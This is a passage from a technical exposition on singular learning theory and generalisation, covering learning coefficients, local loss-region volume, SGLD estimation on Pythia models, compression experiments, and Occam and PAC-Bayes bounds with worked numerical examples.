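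If the prior over two weights is uniform on the square where both lie between −1 and 1, a region's probability is its area divided by 4. For the loss w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc of radius √ε, with probability πε/4. This probability is 7.85 × 10⁻⁵ (13.6 bits) at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 7.85 × 10⁻⁷ (20.3 bits) at ε = 10⁻⁶. Making the tolerance 100 times stricter therefore adds log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, as expected for λ = 1.

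The loss w₁²w₂² is below ε wherever |w₁| × |w₂| is below s = √ε. By symmetry, it is enough to consider positive weights. If w₁ is below s, every w₂ from 0 to 1 is acceptable, which gives an area of s. If w₁ is above s, w₂ has to be below s/w₁, which adds

∫ₛ¹ (s/w₁) dw₁ = s ln(1/s).

The probability is therefore s(1 + ln(1/s)), or √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)). This is 0.0561 (4.2 bits) at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.00791 (7.0 bits) at ε = 10⁻⁶. Comparing the formula with Watanabe's law gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The table also includes a loss that ignores one of the weights and another that Lau and colleagues use as an illustration.

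| Loss | λ | m | Probability of a loss below ε | Bits at 10⁻⁴ | Bits at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1 | πε/4 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 1 | √ε | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1/2 | 2 | √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)) | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 2ε^(1/4) − √ε | 2.4 | 4.0 |

The loss w₁²w₂² comes from a network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero. If the correct output were half the input, the loss would be zero along a smooth curve and m would be 1, so the geometry depends on the data as well as the architecture.

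The law holds only in the limit as ε approaches 0, and convergence can be slow. On a plot of log V against log ε, the slope for w₁²w₂² is 0.41 at ε = 10⁻⁴ and still only 0.44 at 10⁻⁶, because the effect of the logarithm in the formula fades slowly.

### Curvature and degeneracy

Older measures of flatness use the curvature of the loss. If the Hessian H at w* has no zero eigenvalues, V(ε) is proportional to |det H|^(−1/2) ε^(d/2) (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025, *From Global to Local*). Multiplying the loss w₁² + w₂² by 100 divides the area by 100 and adds 6.6 bits at every tolerance, so the change in curvature affects c but leaves λ at 1.

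Degeneracy means that some direction has no curvature at w*, so the determinant of the Hessian is zero and the formula fails. For w₁²w₂², every entry of the Hessian is zero at the origin, so the curvature there gives no information about the shape of the region.

The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along both axes. Away from the line w₁ = 0 it grows in proportion to w₁², which gives a learning coefficient λ of 1/2. It grows much more slowly near the line w₂ = 0, in proportion to w₂⁴, so λ there is 1/4. A region that contains both lines has λ = 1/4, because according to *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the learning coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it. The most degenerate points therefore dominate the volume as ε goes to zero, and enlarging the ball around w* can lower λ but never raise it.

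Lau and colleagues prove that λ does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Rescaling the weights around a ReLU therefore leaves λ the same, although it generally changes the region's probability. Using λ alone removes one arbitrary element of the description length, but only by discarding c.

The general method for calculating λ exactly, resolution of singularities, is intractable for most models. It transforms the coordinates until the loss looks like a product of powers near every point, which gives λ and m. Mathematicians have found λ for some mixture models and small networks, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) covers polynomial losses in two variables. Three-layer networks have upper bounds, but a formula that applies only at the less degenerate optima can give values far from the true ones. *Upper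 Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) extends such bounds to more degenerate points. The largest models with exact values are deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by one matrix after another. Aoyagi derived their coefficients in 2024.

### The tolerance that the data justify

With n independent training examples, there is a natural choice of tolerance. A network whose average loss is ε above the minimum gives the whole dataset a probability lower by a factor of about e^(−nε). This factor is close to 1 if ε is well below 1/n and negligible if ε is well above it. The marginal likelihood Z is therefore roughly the probability that the best network gives to the data, multiplied by V(1/n). Taking logarithms gives

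−log Z ≈ nLₙ(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where Lₙ is the average loss on the training set. Physicists and Bayesian statisticians call −log Z the free energy. For the loss w₁² + w₂², integrating e^(−nL) over the prior gives π/(4n) for large n, which is exactly V(1/n).

The first term measures the network's errors and the second measures the information needed to specify it. The balance between them shifts as data accumulate. Suppose minimum A has a loss of 0.50 nats per example and λ = 10, while minimum B has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, B needs 100 fewer nats for the data but 368 more to specify the network, so most of the posterior is near A. With 100,000 examples, B needs 1,000 fewer nats for the data and 461 more for the network, so most of the posterior is near B. Watanabe calls such a change a phase transition. In a regular model with a fixed number of weights,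 λ is d/2 at every minimum, so differences in λ cannot cause a phase transition.

All this concerns Bayesian learning, where λ/n is also the leading term of the generalisation error. Urdshals and colleagues point out that researchers have seen similar trade-offs between loss and complexity during SGD training, but have no comparable theory for them. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that the predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss and need modification for real networks.

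### A code that charges each hypothesis for its volume

In October 2025, Urdshals and colleagues turned the volume law into a statement about two-part codes. Their code gives short codewords to distributions that many weight settings produce. Its redundancy Rₙ is the number of extra bits it uses compared with a code based on the true distribution q of the data. They prove that

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

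where λ and m belong to q under the given model, and O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded with high probability as n grows.

The proof starts from the finite set of representative distributions, or grid points, mentioned earlier, each with a codeword of length log(total volume / its volume). Every distribution the model can express is within a KL divergence of ε of some grid point, and a grid point's volume is the volume of all the weights whose distributions are within ε of it. Neighbouring regions can overlap, so these volumes do not quite define probabilities, but Urdshals and colleagues argue that a careful choice of grid points keeps the difference small. Alice finds the distribution that fits her data best, sends the nearest grid point, and encodes the data with it.

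Alice should set ε to a constant divided by n, which keeps the encoded data within a bounded amount of its ideal length. With n examples, even the best-fitting distribution typically diverges from q by about 1/n, so a grid much finer than that would lengthen the codewords without noticeably shortening the encoded data. A grid g times coarser than 1/n would shorten the codeword by only about λ log g, but could lengthen the encoded data by an amount proportional to g.

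The remaining part is the codeword, whose length depends on the volume around the chosen grid point. That point varies with the data, whereas Watanabe's law describes the volume around the fixed distribution q. To relate the two volumes, the proof assumes that every distribution in the model gives every outcome at least some fixed positive probability. The KL divergence then behaves much like a squared distance, so any weight setting close to q is also close to a grid point near q, and vice versa, if the tolerance is allowed to grow by a constant factor. Multiplying ε by a constant changes the logarithm of the volume by only a constant. Substituting ε = a/n, for a constant a, into the volume law gives the theorem.

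The theorem requires that q be realisable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it exactly, and that the examples be independent draws from q. It also assumes a finite set of outcomes, a bounded weight space and a loss that is an analytic function of the weights. Networks do not reproduce the distribution of internet text exactly, and successive words are not independent. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption "a severe theoretical weakness" for language. They suggest that each example be a stretch of text the length of the model's context window, since training often draws these stretches almost independently. This covers the pretraining loss, but not what a model learns from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

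For a regular model, the theorem's leading term is (d/2) log n. With a trillion examples, log₂ n is about 40, so this term is about 20 bits per weight. The remainder can also amount to many bits per weight. It stays bounded as n grows for a fixed model, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small for a model with billions of weights.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Lau and colleagues estimate λ from the loss of random networks near the trained one. To see why this works, draw weights near w* with a density proportional to exp(−nβK(w)), where K is the loss above the minimum and β is a positive number called the inverse temperature. If m = 1, the volume with K close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the sampled values of K have a density proportional to

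ε^(λ−1) e^(−nβε).

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average rise in loss by nβ therefore gives λ, and in practice the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average of Lₙ(w) over the samples − Lₙ(w*)).

A degenerate network has a small λ̂ because typical disturbances hardly raise its loss. Unlike calculating the local volume, estimating λ̂ doesn't involve raising radii to powers, so it avoids the enormous spread in radius between directions.

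Lau and colleagues draw the samples with SGLD, the noisy version of SGD that Scherlis and Belrose proposed for thermodynamic integration. An extra term (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² in the exponent keeps the samples near w*. The recommended value of β from Watanabe's theory is 1/log n, which makes the estimate unbiased as n grows, provided the samples follow the intended distribution.

There is no proof that SGLD's samples follow the intended distribution. Existing guarantees require the gradient to grow at most in proportion to the distance from the minimum, or impose similar conditions. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that the loss of a linear network with N layers has degree 2N in the weights, so these conditions fail when there is more than one layer. In a basic version of the method, a gradient that grows faster than this can make the samples diverge.

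The method nevertheless gives good results where the exact answer is known. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely followed Aoyagi's exact values, even when they were based on weights found by SGD instead of the true optimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland later compared five samplers on such networks, and the best was a version of SGLD that adapts the step size for each weight. They consider the reason for this success an open theoretical problem, since the results on convergence do not explain it. Nobody has exact values for ordinary networks, and Lau and colleagues recommend using the estimates to compare networks under similar conditions. In one comparison, a ResNet18 image classifier had a lower estimated λ when they trained it with a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum.

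The pull towards w* can strongly affect the estimate. In a direction where the loss is ½hw², with w the distance from w*, the exact average contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ)

to λ̂, instead of the ½ that a curved direction contributes in theory. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 for the Pythia models. If the sampler worked perfectly and used these settings directly, a direction with curvature h = 10 would count as 0.25, and one with h = 0.1 as only 0.005. The estimate would then mostly reflect the most sharply curved directions.

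### Compressing the Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested whether λ̂ predicts how far one can compress a real language model. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved after 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training runs appeared unstable.

The main method was quantisation, which rounds every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values. The range of these values was chosen to keep the loss as low as possible, and weights outside it were clipped. The critical n_q is the smallest number of intervals at which the loss rises by at most 0.5. This tolerance was chosen because the loss began to rise steeply around there. Other tolerances gave similar curves. A rise of 0.5 is still large because, measured in nats, it reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct next token by 39 per cent.

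The critical n_q rose with λ̂ during training. Straight lines fitted only to selected ranges of checkpoints accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation (R² ≈ 0.98). Quantisation failed altogether at step 90,000 for the models with 14 million and 70 million weights.

Other kinds of compression gave weaker support:

- Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones mostly became harder as λ̂ rose, except late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model.
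- Models with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less random noise when the noise was proportional to the size of each weight. Noise of a fixed size gave a less clear pattern, probably because the weights change in size during training.
- Removing attention heads gave curves too irregular for a comparison with λ̂.

A simple volume argument motivates the quantisation experiment. A grid of spacing h divides weight space into cells of volume h^d. A cell can fit inside the region of acceptable loss only if its volume is at most V(ε), which suggests that each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell with a small enough volume can still extend outside the region. For the loss w₁² at ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives 3.3 bits for each of the two weights. Rounding w₁ accurately enough takes 6.6 bits, and a grid with equal spacing in every direction must also use 6.6 bits for w₂, which has no effect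 on the loss.

The formula also predicts a straight line for the number of bits, log₂ n_q, whereas the results section describes one for n_q itself. The values the formula gives are also far too small. The estimates of λ for Pythia are in the hundreds, and with λ = 500, a tolerance of 0.5 and 6.9 billion weights, the formula gives 7 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight. It leaves out the constant c, which could easily add several bits per weight. The experiment therefore shows that sensitivity to rounding and λ̂ rise together, but it does not confirm the formula.

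Even this association may simply reflect that both quantities generally increase during training. Urdshals and colleagues found that plotting the critical n_q against the training step instead of λ̂ gave curves of much the same shape. Comparing models with similar training but different λ̂ would be a stronger test.

They acknowledge that values in the hundreds are unrealistic for models of this size and that the results are sensitive to β. The theoretically recommended value of β was too small for stable sampling, so they compared λ̂ only between checkpoints of the same model with the same settings. The runs were also short, with four chains of 100 or 200 steps each, although one estimate for the largest model still took about 3.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

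### Why the local volume shows no degeneracy

Scherlis and Belrose measured the local volume of Pythia 31M at a range of KL cutoffs. Log volume plotted against log cutoff was consistent with a straight line of slope d/2, the value expected for a regular model with d parameters. For Pythia 31M this slope is about 15.5 million, so making the cutoff ten times stricter adds about 51 million bits to the description length. The ConvNeXt image classifier gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² nats, but at 10⁻⁶ limited numerical precision disrupted the binary search.

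Estimates of the learning coefficient are always well below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the discrepancy arises because they measured KL divergence from the anchor, which may be less degenerate than the training loss, and because their Gaussian prior limits the contribution of flat directions.

The choice of KL divergence could explain part of it. If a network reproduced the true distribution exactly, its excess loss and the KL divergence would be the same function. Real networks do not, so moving the weights in some directions may change the outputs, and therefore the divergence, while the average loss stays flat.

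The Gaussian prior is a less convincing explanation. Along a completely flat axis, the total prior probability is 1 at every cutoff, so that axis adds nothing to the slope. More generally, a smooth, positive prior changes c but not λ.

Neither reason can explain the full slope on Pythia 31M. At least 10 million of its weights are for tokens missing from the test passages, so they cannot affect the measured divergence. The true exponent is therefore at most half of the remaining 21 million, or 10.5 million.

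The difference probably comes from the estimator itself. Close to the anchor, the divergence in direction u is about ½r² uᵀHu, where r is the distance and H the Hessian. A random direction has a small component along every axis, so uᵀHu is positive even if most axes are flat. The radius at cutoff ε is then √(2ε/uᵀHu), and raising it to the power d gives a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), however many flat axes there are. A smaller exponent would appear only if the estimator sampled the extremely rare directions that lie almost entirely along flat axes. A preconditioner changes how often such directions are sampled, but the radius along each one still grows as √ε.

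To test the prior's role, Scherlis and Belrose propose removing the Gaussian from the volume calculation and adding a quadratic term to the cost instead, much as the estimator of λ does. Measuring the loss and the KL divergence on the same network would test the role of the cost. The volume estimator could be tested on a deep linear network whose exact λ is well below d/2. If the slope still came out at d/2, the method would be unable to detect degeneracy. SGLD sampling with KL divergence as the cost would be another check, since it estimates the exponent without measuring radii.

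### When the exponent and the volume disagree

λ and V(ε) could rank two networks in opposite orders even if both were measured perfectly. Suppose network A has the loss 10⁻⁴(w₁² + w₂²) on the same square as before, and network B has the loss 10⁴w₁². A is regular with λ = 1. B has λ = 1/2 because its loss doesn't depend on w₂, so B is simpler as measured by λ. But A's loss rises much more slowly than B's as w₁ moves away from zero. At ε = 10⁻⁶, A's region has probability 0.00785 and B's has probability 10⁻⁵, so A takes 7.0 bits and B takes 16.6. B has the larger region only at tolerances below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹².

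In general, if m = 1 for both networks, they have equal volumes when

log(1/ε) = (log c_A − log c_B) / (λ_A − λ_B).

The effect of a difference in λ grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), so a large difference in c can outweigh it at any practical tolerance. For example, if λ differs by 1,000 and c by a million bits, the order by volume changes only at ε = 2^(−1000), and a tolerance of 1/n reaches that only with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ training examples. If λ differs by a million instead, the volumes are equal at ε = 1/2, and λ decides the order at every stricter tolerance.

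Whether a direction counts as flat or curved also depends on the tolerance. If a weight between −1 and 1 adds 10⁻⁸w² to the loss, it adds nothing to the description length at tolerances above 10⁻⁸, because no value of the weight raises the loss that much. Below 10⁻⁸, each halving of the tolerance adds half a bit. In the limit that defines λ, this weight therefore counts as much as one with high curvature, even though it adds nothing at a tolerance of 0.01. Real networks can have curvatures spread over many orders of magnitude, so the slope of log V against log ε may keep changing across the whole practical range. Scherlis and Belrose therefore study V at every cutoff rather than its limiting exponent. They also want to compare networks that may have little in common, and that comparison depends on c as well as λ.

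## What a short description guarantees about generalisation

If a function has a short description and fits many examples, it is probably right most of the time. A function that is often wrong is unlikely to fit many examples by luck, and few functions have short descriptions, so it is unlikely that any of them is often wrong and still fits the examples.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as all future examples. The error ε(f) of a function f is the probability that it gets a new example wrong. Choose a prior P over functions before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all n examples satisfies

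ε(f) ≤ (ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / n.

The proof has three steps:

1. A function with error ε gets all n examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. Call a function bad if its error is above the limit in the formula. Substituting the limit for ε shows that a bad function f fits all the examples with probability below δP(f).
3. The probability that at least one bad function fits is at most the sum of δP(f) over all bad functions. The values of P add up to at most 1, so this sum is at most δ.

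With δ = 0.05, ln 1/δ is 3.0. Given 1,000 examples, a function that takes 100 bits (69.3 nats) to describe has an error of at most (69.3 + 3.0)/1,000 = 7.2 per cent. For a function that takes 600 bits, the limit is 42 per cent.

Keeping (1 − ε)ⁿ in the first step instead of e^(−εn) gives a slightly tighter limit, 1 − exp(−(ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ)/n). The two functions then have limits of 7.0 and 34 per cent. A bound is vacuous if it is no better than guessing. With K equally common classes, guessing is wrong a fraction 1 − 1/K of the time, and the tighter limit is lower than this only if

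ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ < n ln K.

The right-hand side is the length of the uncompressed labels in nats, so the bound guarantees better performance than guessing only if the description is shorter than those labels.

The proof does not require f to be simple in any everyday sense. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, point out that a small class can consist entirely of complicated models. For example, someone could pick 1,024 random-looking functions in advance and give each a prior probability of 1/1,024. Each function then takes 10 bits to describe, and any that fits 1,000 examples has an error of at most 1.0 per cent.

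If all functions in a class are equally probable, ln 1/P(f) is the logarithm of the size of the class. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) use this to explain why the unbiased learner got steadily worse as they raised the limit on complexity in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their study of tanh networks. Each extra bit of permitted complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. With their 100 training examples, that adds ln 2/100, or 0.7 percentage points, to the bound.

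### From one function to a region

A region of low training loss usually contains many functions, each of which may be far less probable than the region. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply to a network drawn from a distribution Q over weights or functions, and they replace ln 1/P(f) with KL(Q‖P). If Q is the prior P restricted to a region R, this term equals ln 1/P(R), as in the bits-back code.

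Let U be the set of functions that fit the training data, and P(U) the total prior probability of the weights that produce them. Valle Pérez and colleagues use the following version for two-class problems, where ε̄ is the average error of networks drawn from the prior restricted to those weights:

−ln(1 − ε̄) ≤ (ln 1/P(U) + ln(2n/δ)) / (n − 1).

Suppose the region has probability 2^(−100) and consists of 2⁵⁰⁰ functions with probability 2^(−600) each. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the average error over the region is at most 7.7 per cent. Even the tighter form of the Occam bound only limits each function's error to 34 per cent. The Occam bound is weaker because it counts all 600 bits, 500 of which specify which of the fitting functions was drawn. The bound on the average leaves those 500 bits out.

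The lower limit applies only to the average over such draws. If training picks one function from the region in some other way, that function could be among the worst in it.

### Random guesses as a list of hypotheses

The Guess and Check procedure shows more concretely why the probability of a region limits the error of a network drawn from it. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues analysed it in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024), as did Berchenko (2024), who called it the "naive algorithm".

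As in the code based on Guess and Check, we fix a list of random networks before seeing the data, then take the first one that fits. Let p be the probability that a random network computes the target function, which produced the labels. The target fits every possible training set, so the search takes at most 1/p draws on average. The chosen network therefore comes from a list of about 1/p functions fixed in advance, which Pakman and colleagues call an effective hypothesis class. The logarithm of its size is ln 1/p, the target's description length in nats, regardless of how many other functions the architecture can compute.

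This is not yet a proof, because the length of the search depends on the training set. Buzaglo and colleagues get round the problem by allowing for a much longer list, which costs little. A list 1,000 times as long adds only ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. They prove that the chosen network has an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

n > (ln 1/p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For a target of 100 bits, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit is 8.0 per cent. This is slightly higher than the PAC-Bayes limit of 7.7 per cent, but it applies to a single draw rather than an average. A related result with the same numbers is that, for at least 95 per cent of training sets, networks with errors of 9.1 per cent or more make up less than 5 per cent of the region's prior probability.

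Every network that computes the target also fits the data, so P(U) is at least p, and the region of fitting networks never has a longer description than the target. (Buzaglo and colleagues reverse this inequality in one remark.) Choosing the most probable, and therefore simplest, function that fits the data would follow Occam's razor directly, but the generalisation guarantee would be about the same as for a randomly drawn network that fits.

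To show that p need not be tiny in a large network, Buzaglo and colleagues assume that a much narrower network, the teacher, computes the target exactly. Suppose both networks have one hidden layer and no bias terms, and each weight has Q equally probable values, including zero. The wide network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its hidden units copy the teacher's and the rest have output weights of zero, since their input weights can then take any value. With d₀ inputs, d* hidden units in the teacher and d in the wide network, this fixes d₀d* + d weights, so p is at least Q^(−(d₀d* + d)).

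For example, suppose there are 20 inputs, 3 units in the teacher, 1,000 units in the wide network and four possible values per weight. Listing all 21,000 weights of the wide network takes 42,000 bits, while the teacher's function takes at most 2 × 1,060 = 2,120 bits. With 50,000 examples, the guarantee is an error of at most 58 per cent using the first figure and 3.0 per cent using the second.

No one knows whether real image datasets have such teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small a teacher their bound would require on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For the bound to match ResNet18's error of about 30 per cent, the teacher could have only an eighth as many channels in each layer as ResNet18, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet50's error of 25 per cent, it could have only about 159,000 weights. The teacher would also have to label every image correctly,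 which no network has achieved even on handwritten digits. Even if such a small network exists, standard training might fail to find it.

### What the bounds leave open

All these results are upper limits, so a function with a long description can still generalise perfectly. Mingard and colleagues give an example with five yes-or-no inputs, the truth table that repeats 1001 eight times. It is very simple, but none of 10⁸ random networks computed it, so its description is probably longer than 25 bits. If a trained network learned it from 24 independent examples, the tighter Occam bound could guarantee only an error below 57 per cent, although the network would make no errors. Sterkenburg and colleagues make the same point about learning theory in general, that good generalisation is possible without a guarantee of it.

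The prior must also be independent of the examples that count towards n. Otherwise, someone could look at the 1,000 labels and then put all the prior probability on a table that lists them. The table would have a description length of zero, so the bound would put its error at no more than 0.3 per cent, even though its answers on new inputs could be worthless. One legitimate way to improve the prior is to choose it using part of the training set and apply the bound to the rest. Another is to prepare 1,000 priors in advance and use whichever suits the data best, which adds 10 bits to the description length.

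Label noise limits how low an error rate the bound can guarantee for a network that fits every training label. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a two-class problem are wrong at random. The probabilities of fitting different sets of labels add up to at most 1, so −log₂ P(U) averages at least 0.469 bits per label. At 0.469 bits per label, the PAC-Bayes bound on the error rate stays above 27 per cent however large n is. Yet the network might disagree with only slightly more than 10 per cent of new labels, and 10 per cent is the lowest rate possible with this noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a related limit on classical bounds. If a network makes no training errors on noisy data, its test error exceeds its training error by at least the noise rate, however much data there is.

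### Measured volumes against real training sets

An image classifier with a local volume of 10^(−1,000,000) takes 3.3 million bits to describe. That is about one bit per weight for a network the size of the ConvNeXt classifier that Scherlis and Belrose measured, which has 3.4 million weights. The 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 take only 166,000 bits uncompressed, so the bound is vacuous, and it would remain so with any training set of fewer than a million images.

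The estimator tends to underestimate volumes, which probably explains part of the excess, but this loosens the bound without invalidating it. The choice of region also matters, because fitting the labels only requires ranking the correct class first, and many networks outside the anchor's KL region do that too. For a typical network from the low-loss region, the relevant probability is that of the whole region.

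Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated this larger probability in 2018. They trained networks on 10,000 images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, with the ten classes merged into two. The last column of the table comes from solving their bound for P(U) with δ = 0.05, and the exact value of δ makes little difference.

| Network and data | Actual error | Bound | Implied length of the zero-error region |
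|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST | 2.3% | 13.4% | 2,100 bits |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 7.1% | 17.5% | 2,800 bits |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 32.0% | 48.5% | 9,600 bits |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 3.1% | 16.9% | 2,700 bits |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 7.0% | 18.8% | 3,000 bits |
| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 51.8% | 10,500 bits |

The uncompressed labels take 10,000 bits, so the last bound is vacuous and the other CIFAR-10 bound nearly is. On MNIST, the region takes about a fifth as many bits as the labels. These lengths are thousands of bits, not millions. Replacing some labels with random ones lowered P(U) by many orders of magnitude and raised both the bound and the actual error.

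The figures are not strict guarantees. Valle Pérez and colleagues could not measure P(U) directly, so they treated each network as infinitely wide. In that limit, the outputs of random networks on any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution with a known covariance. They needed a second approximation to turn this distribution into the probability of a set of labels. In a test on ten MNIST images, the Gaussian distribution matched the frequencies from real random networks very closely. With 1,000 inputs, two methods for the second approximation gave log probabilities that differed by less than about 10 per cent. The bounds also assume that SGD samples networks from the zero-error region roughly in proportion to the prior.

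### Compressing the trained network

Wilson (2025) emphasises in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the Occam bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the data, even one the training algorithm doesn't use. So the prior doesn't have to be the distribution used for initialisation, and a poor choice only loosens the bound. The size of a compressed file can therefore replace the probability under random weights.

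The procedure is to train a network in the usual way, compress it and measure the error of the compressed version on the training set. If the file has C bits, the description takes at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C nats. The second term covers the cost of telling the receiver where the file ends. Compression can introduce training errors, so the bound has to allow for them:

error on new data ≤ training error + √((ln 1/P(f) + ln 1/δ) / 2n).

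The square root makes this limit weaker than the one for a perfect fit. At 100 bits and 1,000 examples, it is 19 percentage points above the training error, whereas the limit for a perfect fit was 7.2 per cent. For a ten-class problem with 50,000 images and no training errors, the limit is below the 90 per cent error of guessing only if the file is smaller than about 15 kilobytes. With a file of 10,000 bits, the limit would be 26 per cent.

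Networks with millions of weights do not normally fit into files that small. But training can favour solutions that compress well, and the file needs to preserve only the network's classifications. Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression in 2022 to prove that a network with millions of weights had an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, with at least 95 per cent probability. Wilson also reports that some recent bounds of this type get tighter as networks grow, because larger networks can take up less memory after training and compression.

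Dziugaite and Roy obtained an earlier non-vacuous result in 2017 by applying PAC-Bayes to random networks drawn from a distribution around trained weights. Their bounds were informative for MNIST with true labels and vacuous with random ones. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the original random-label experiments, later argued that any useful measure of generalisation must distinguish the two cases. Measures based only on network size cannot, because the network is the same size in both.

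### Why language models are different

Language models have far more training data per weight. ConvNeXt has 68 weights for each CIFAR-10 image, while a compute-optimal language model trains on about 20 tokens for each weight. If each token counted as an independent example, a description of one bit per weight would come to only about a twentieth of a bit per example.

The loss on a token has no upper limit, since a model can give the correct token a probability close to zero. Mixing the model's prediction with a uniform distribution sets a limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 per cent of the weight on the uniform part, the loss lies in a range about 13 nats wide, and the mixing adds at most about 0.1 nats to the training loss. The square-root term in the bound must then be multiplied by 13.

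| Description length, at 20 tokens per weight | Added to the training loss |
|---|---|
| 1 bit per weight | 1.7 nats per token |
| 4 bits per weight | 3.4 nats per token |
| 32 bits per weight | 9.7 nats per token |

Guessing uniformly gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so a model with a training loss of 3 nats would have a non-vacuous bound in the first two cases but not in the third. The requential codes of Qiu and colleagues came close to one bit per weight for models trained on this amount of data.

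Under these assumptions, even the estimated local volume would give a meaningful guarantee for Pythia 31M. Its description takes 8.3×10⁸ nats, but EleutherAI trained the Pythia models on about 300 billion tokens, so the bound would add only 0.5 nats to the average training loss of the networks in the region. The same kind of estimate is useless for an image classifier because it is trained on far less data.

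However, the bound depends heavily on treating tokens as independent. If we count only whole passages of 2,048 tokens as independent, there are about 150 million examples instead of 300 billion, and the addition for Pythia 31M rises from 0.5 to 22 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. At 20 tokens per weight and one bit per weight, the addition rises from 1.7 to 77 nats.

Useful bounds for language models have to handle dependence between tokens. One way is to compare the loss on each token with the loss expected given the text before it. These differences average out even when the tokens depend on one another. The resulting guarantee covers new continuations of the training passages, so it is weaker than a guarantee for entirely new passages. Wilson credits Lotfi and colleagues with non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with billions of weights.

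Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied compute-optimal models, which keep the same number of weights per training token as they grow. That ratio therefore cannot explain why larger models would have tighter generalisation bounds. The researchers attribute the improvement to the variance of the loss and the harm done by rounding the weights, which both fall as models grow.

### Does a preference for simplicity explain generalisation?

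Wilson argues that these bounds explain most of what seems mysterious about deep learning. He thinks a learner should be able to express almost any function but softly prefer simple ones, instead of having a hard limit on what it can express. His example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty on its coefficients that grows with the power of x. The penalty keeps the higher coefficients near zero when the data lie on a straight line, but the polynomial can still fit data with a more complicated shape. In tests on three problems with training sets of various sizes, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did at least as well as both an ordinary 15th-degree polynomial and a quadratic.

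A high-degree polynomial of this kind can also fit random noise perfectly, so it combines memorising and generalising in the same way that seemed puzzling in neural networks. Classical bounds cannot explain this because they depend on the size of the whole class, and a class that can fit any labels is too large. The Occam bound can explain it because it penalises each function separately, according to that function's description length.

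The argument also needs the premise that simple functions fit real data. The no-free-lunch theorems show why. Suppose there are 128 possible inputs and a network has seen the labels of 64. For each unseen input, half of the targets that agree with the training data assign the label 1 and half assign 0. Averaged over these targets, every learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, even one that favours simple functions. The Occam bound is consistent with this because, for a typical target, no function that fits the labels has a description shorter than the labels themselves.

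Wilson takes the missing premise from Goldblum and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that neural networks and real-world data tend towards low Kolmogorov complexity. They also found a stronger preference for simple sequences in larger language models. If the two tendencies match, one kind of network can learn many tasks.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this makes an assumption about the data look like a general principle of method. Classical theory guarantees that if a class of models is small enough, training error is close to true error for every model in it, whatever distribution the data come from. They know of no comparable theorem that links the simplicity of an individual model to generalisation. They acknowledge the compression bounds, but reply that these are tight only when the models that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Simplicity also depends on the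 language used to describe the model, so explaining why a preference for simple models works would require explaining why the data suit that language. They suggest that part of the reason may be how people collect and organise datasets.

This objection applies to the explanation but does not weaken the bound. If a network fits 50,000 independent examples and a short file reproduces it, the guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. The bound does not explain why such a file exists for photographs with true labels. Mingard and colleagues conclude that any justification of Occam's razor needs some prior knowledge about the task, but that this knowledge need not concern simplicity. For example, if we know that exactly 32 of the 128 entries in a truth table are 1, always answering 0 is wrong only a quarter of the time, even if the 32 entries are in random places.

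### Marginal likelihood and the choice between models

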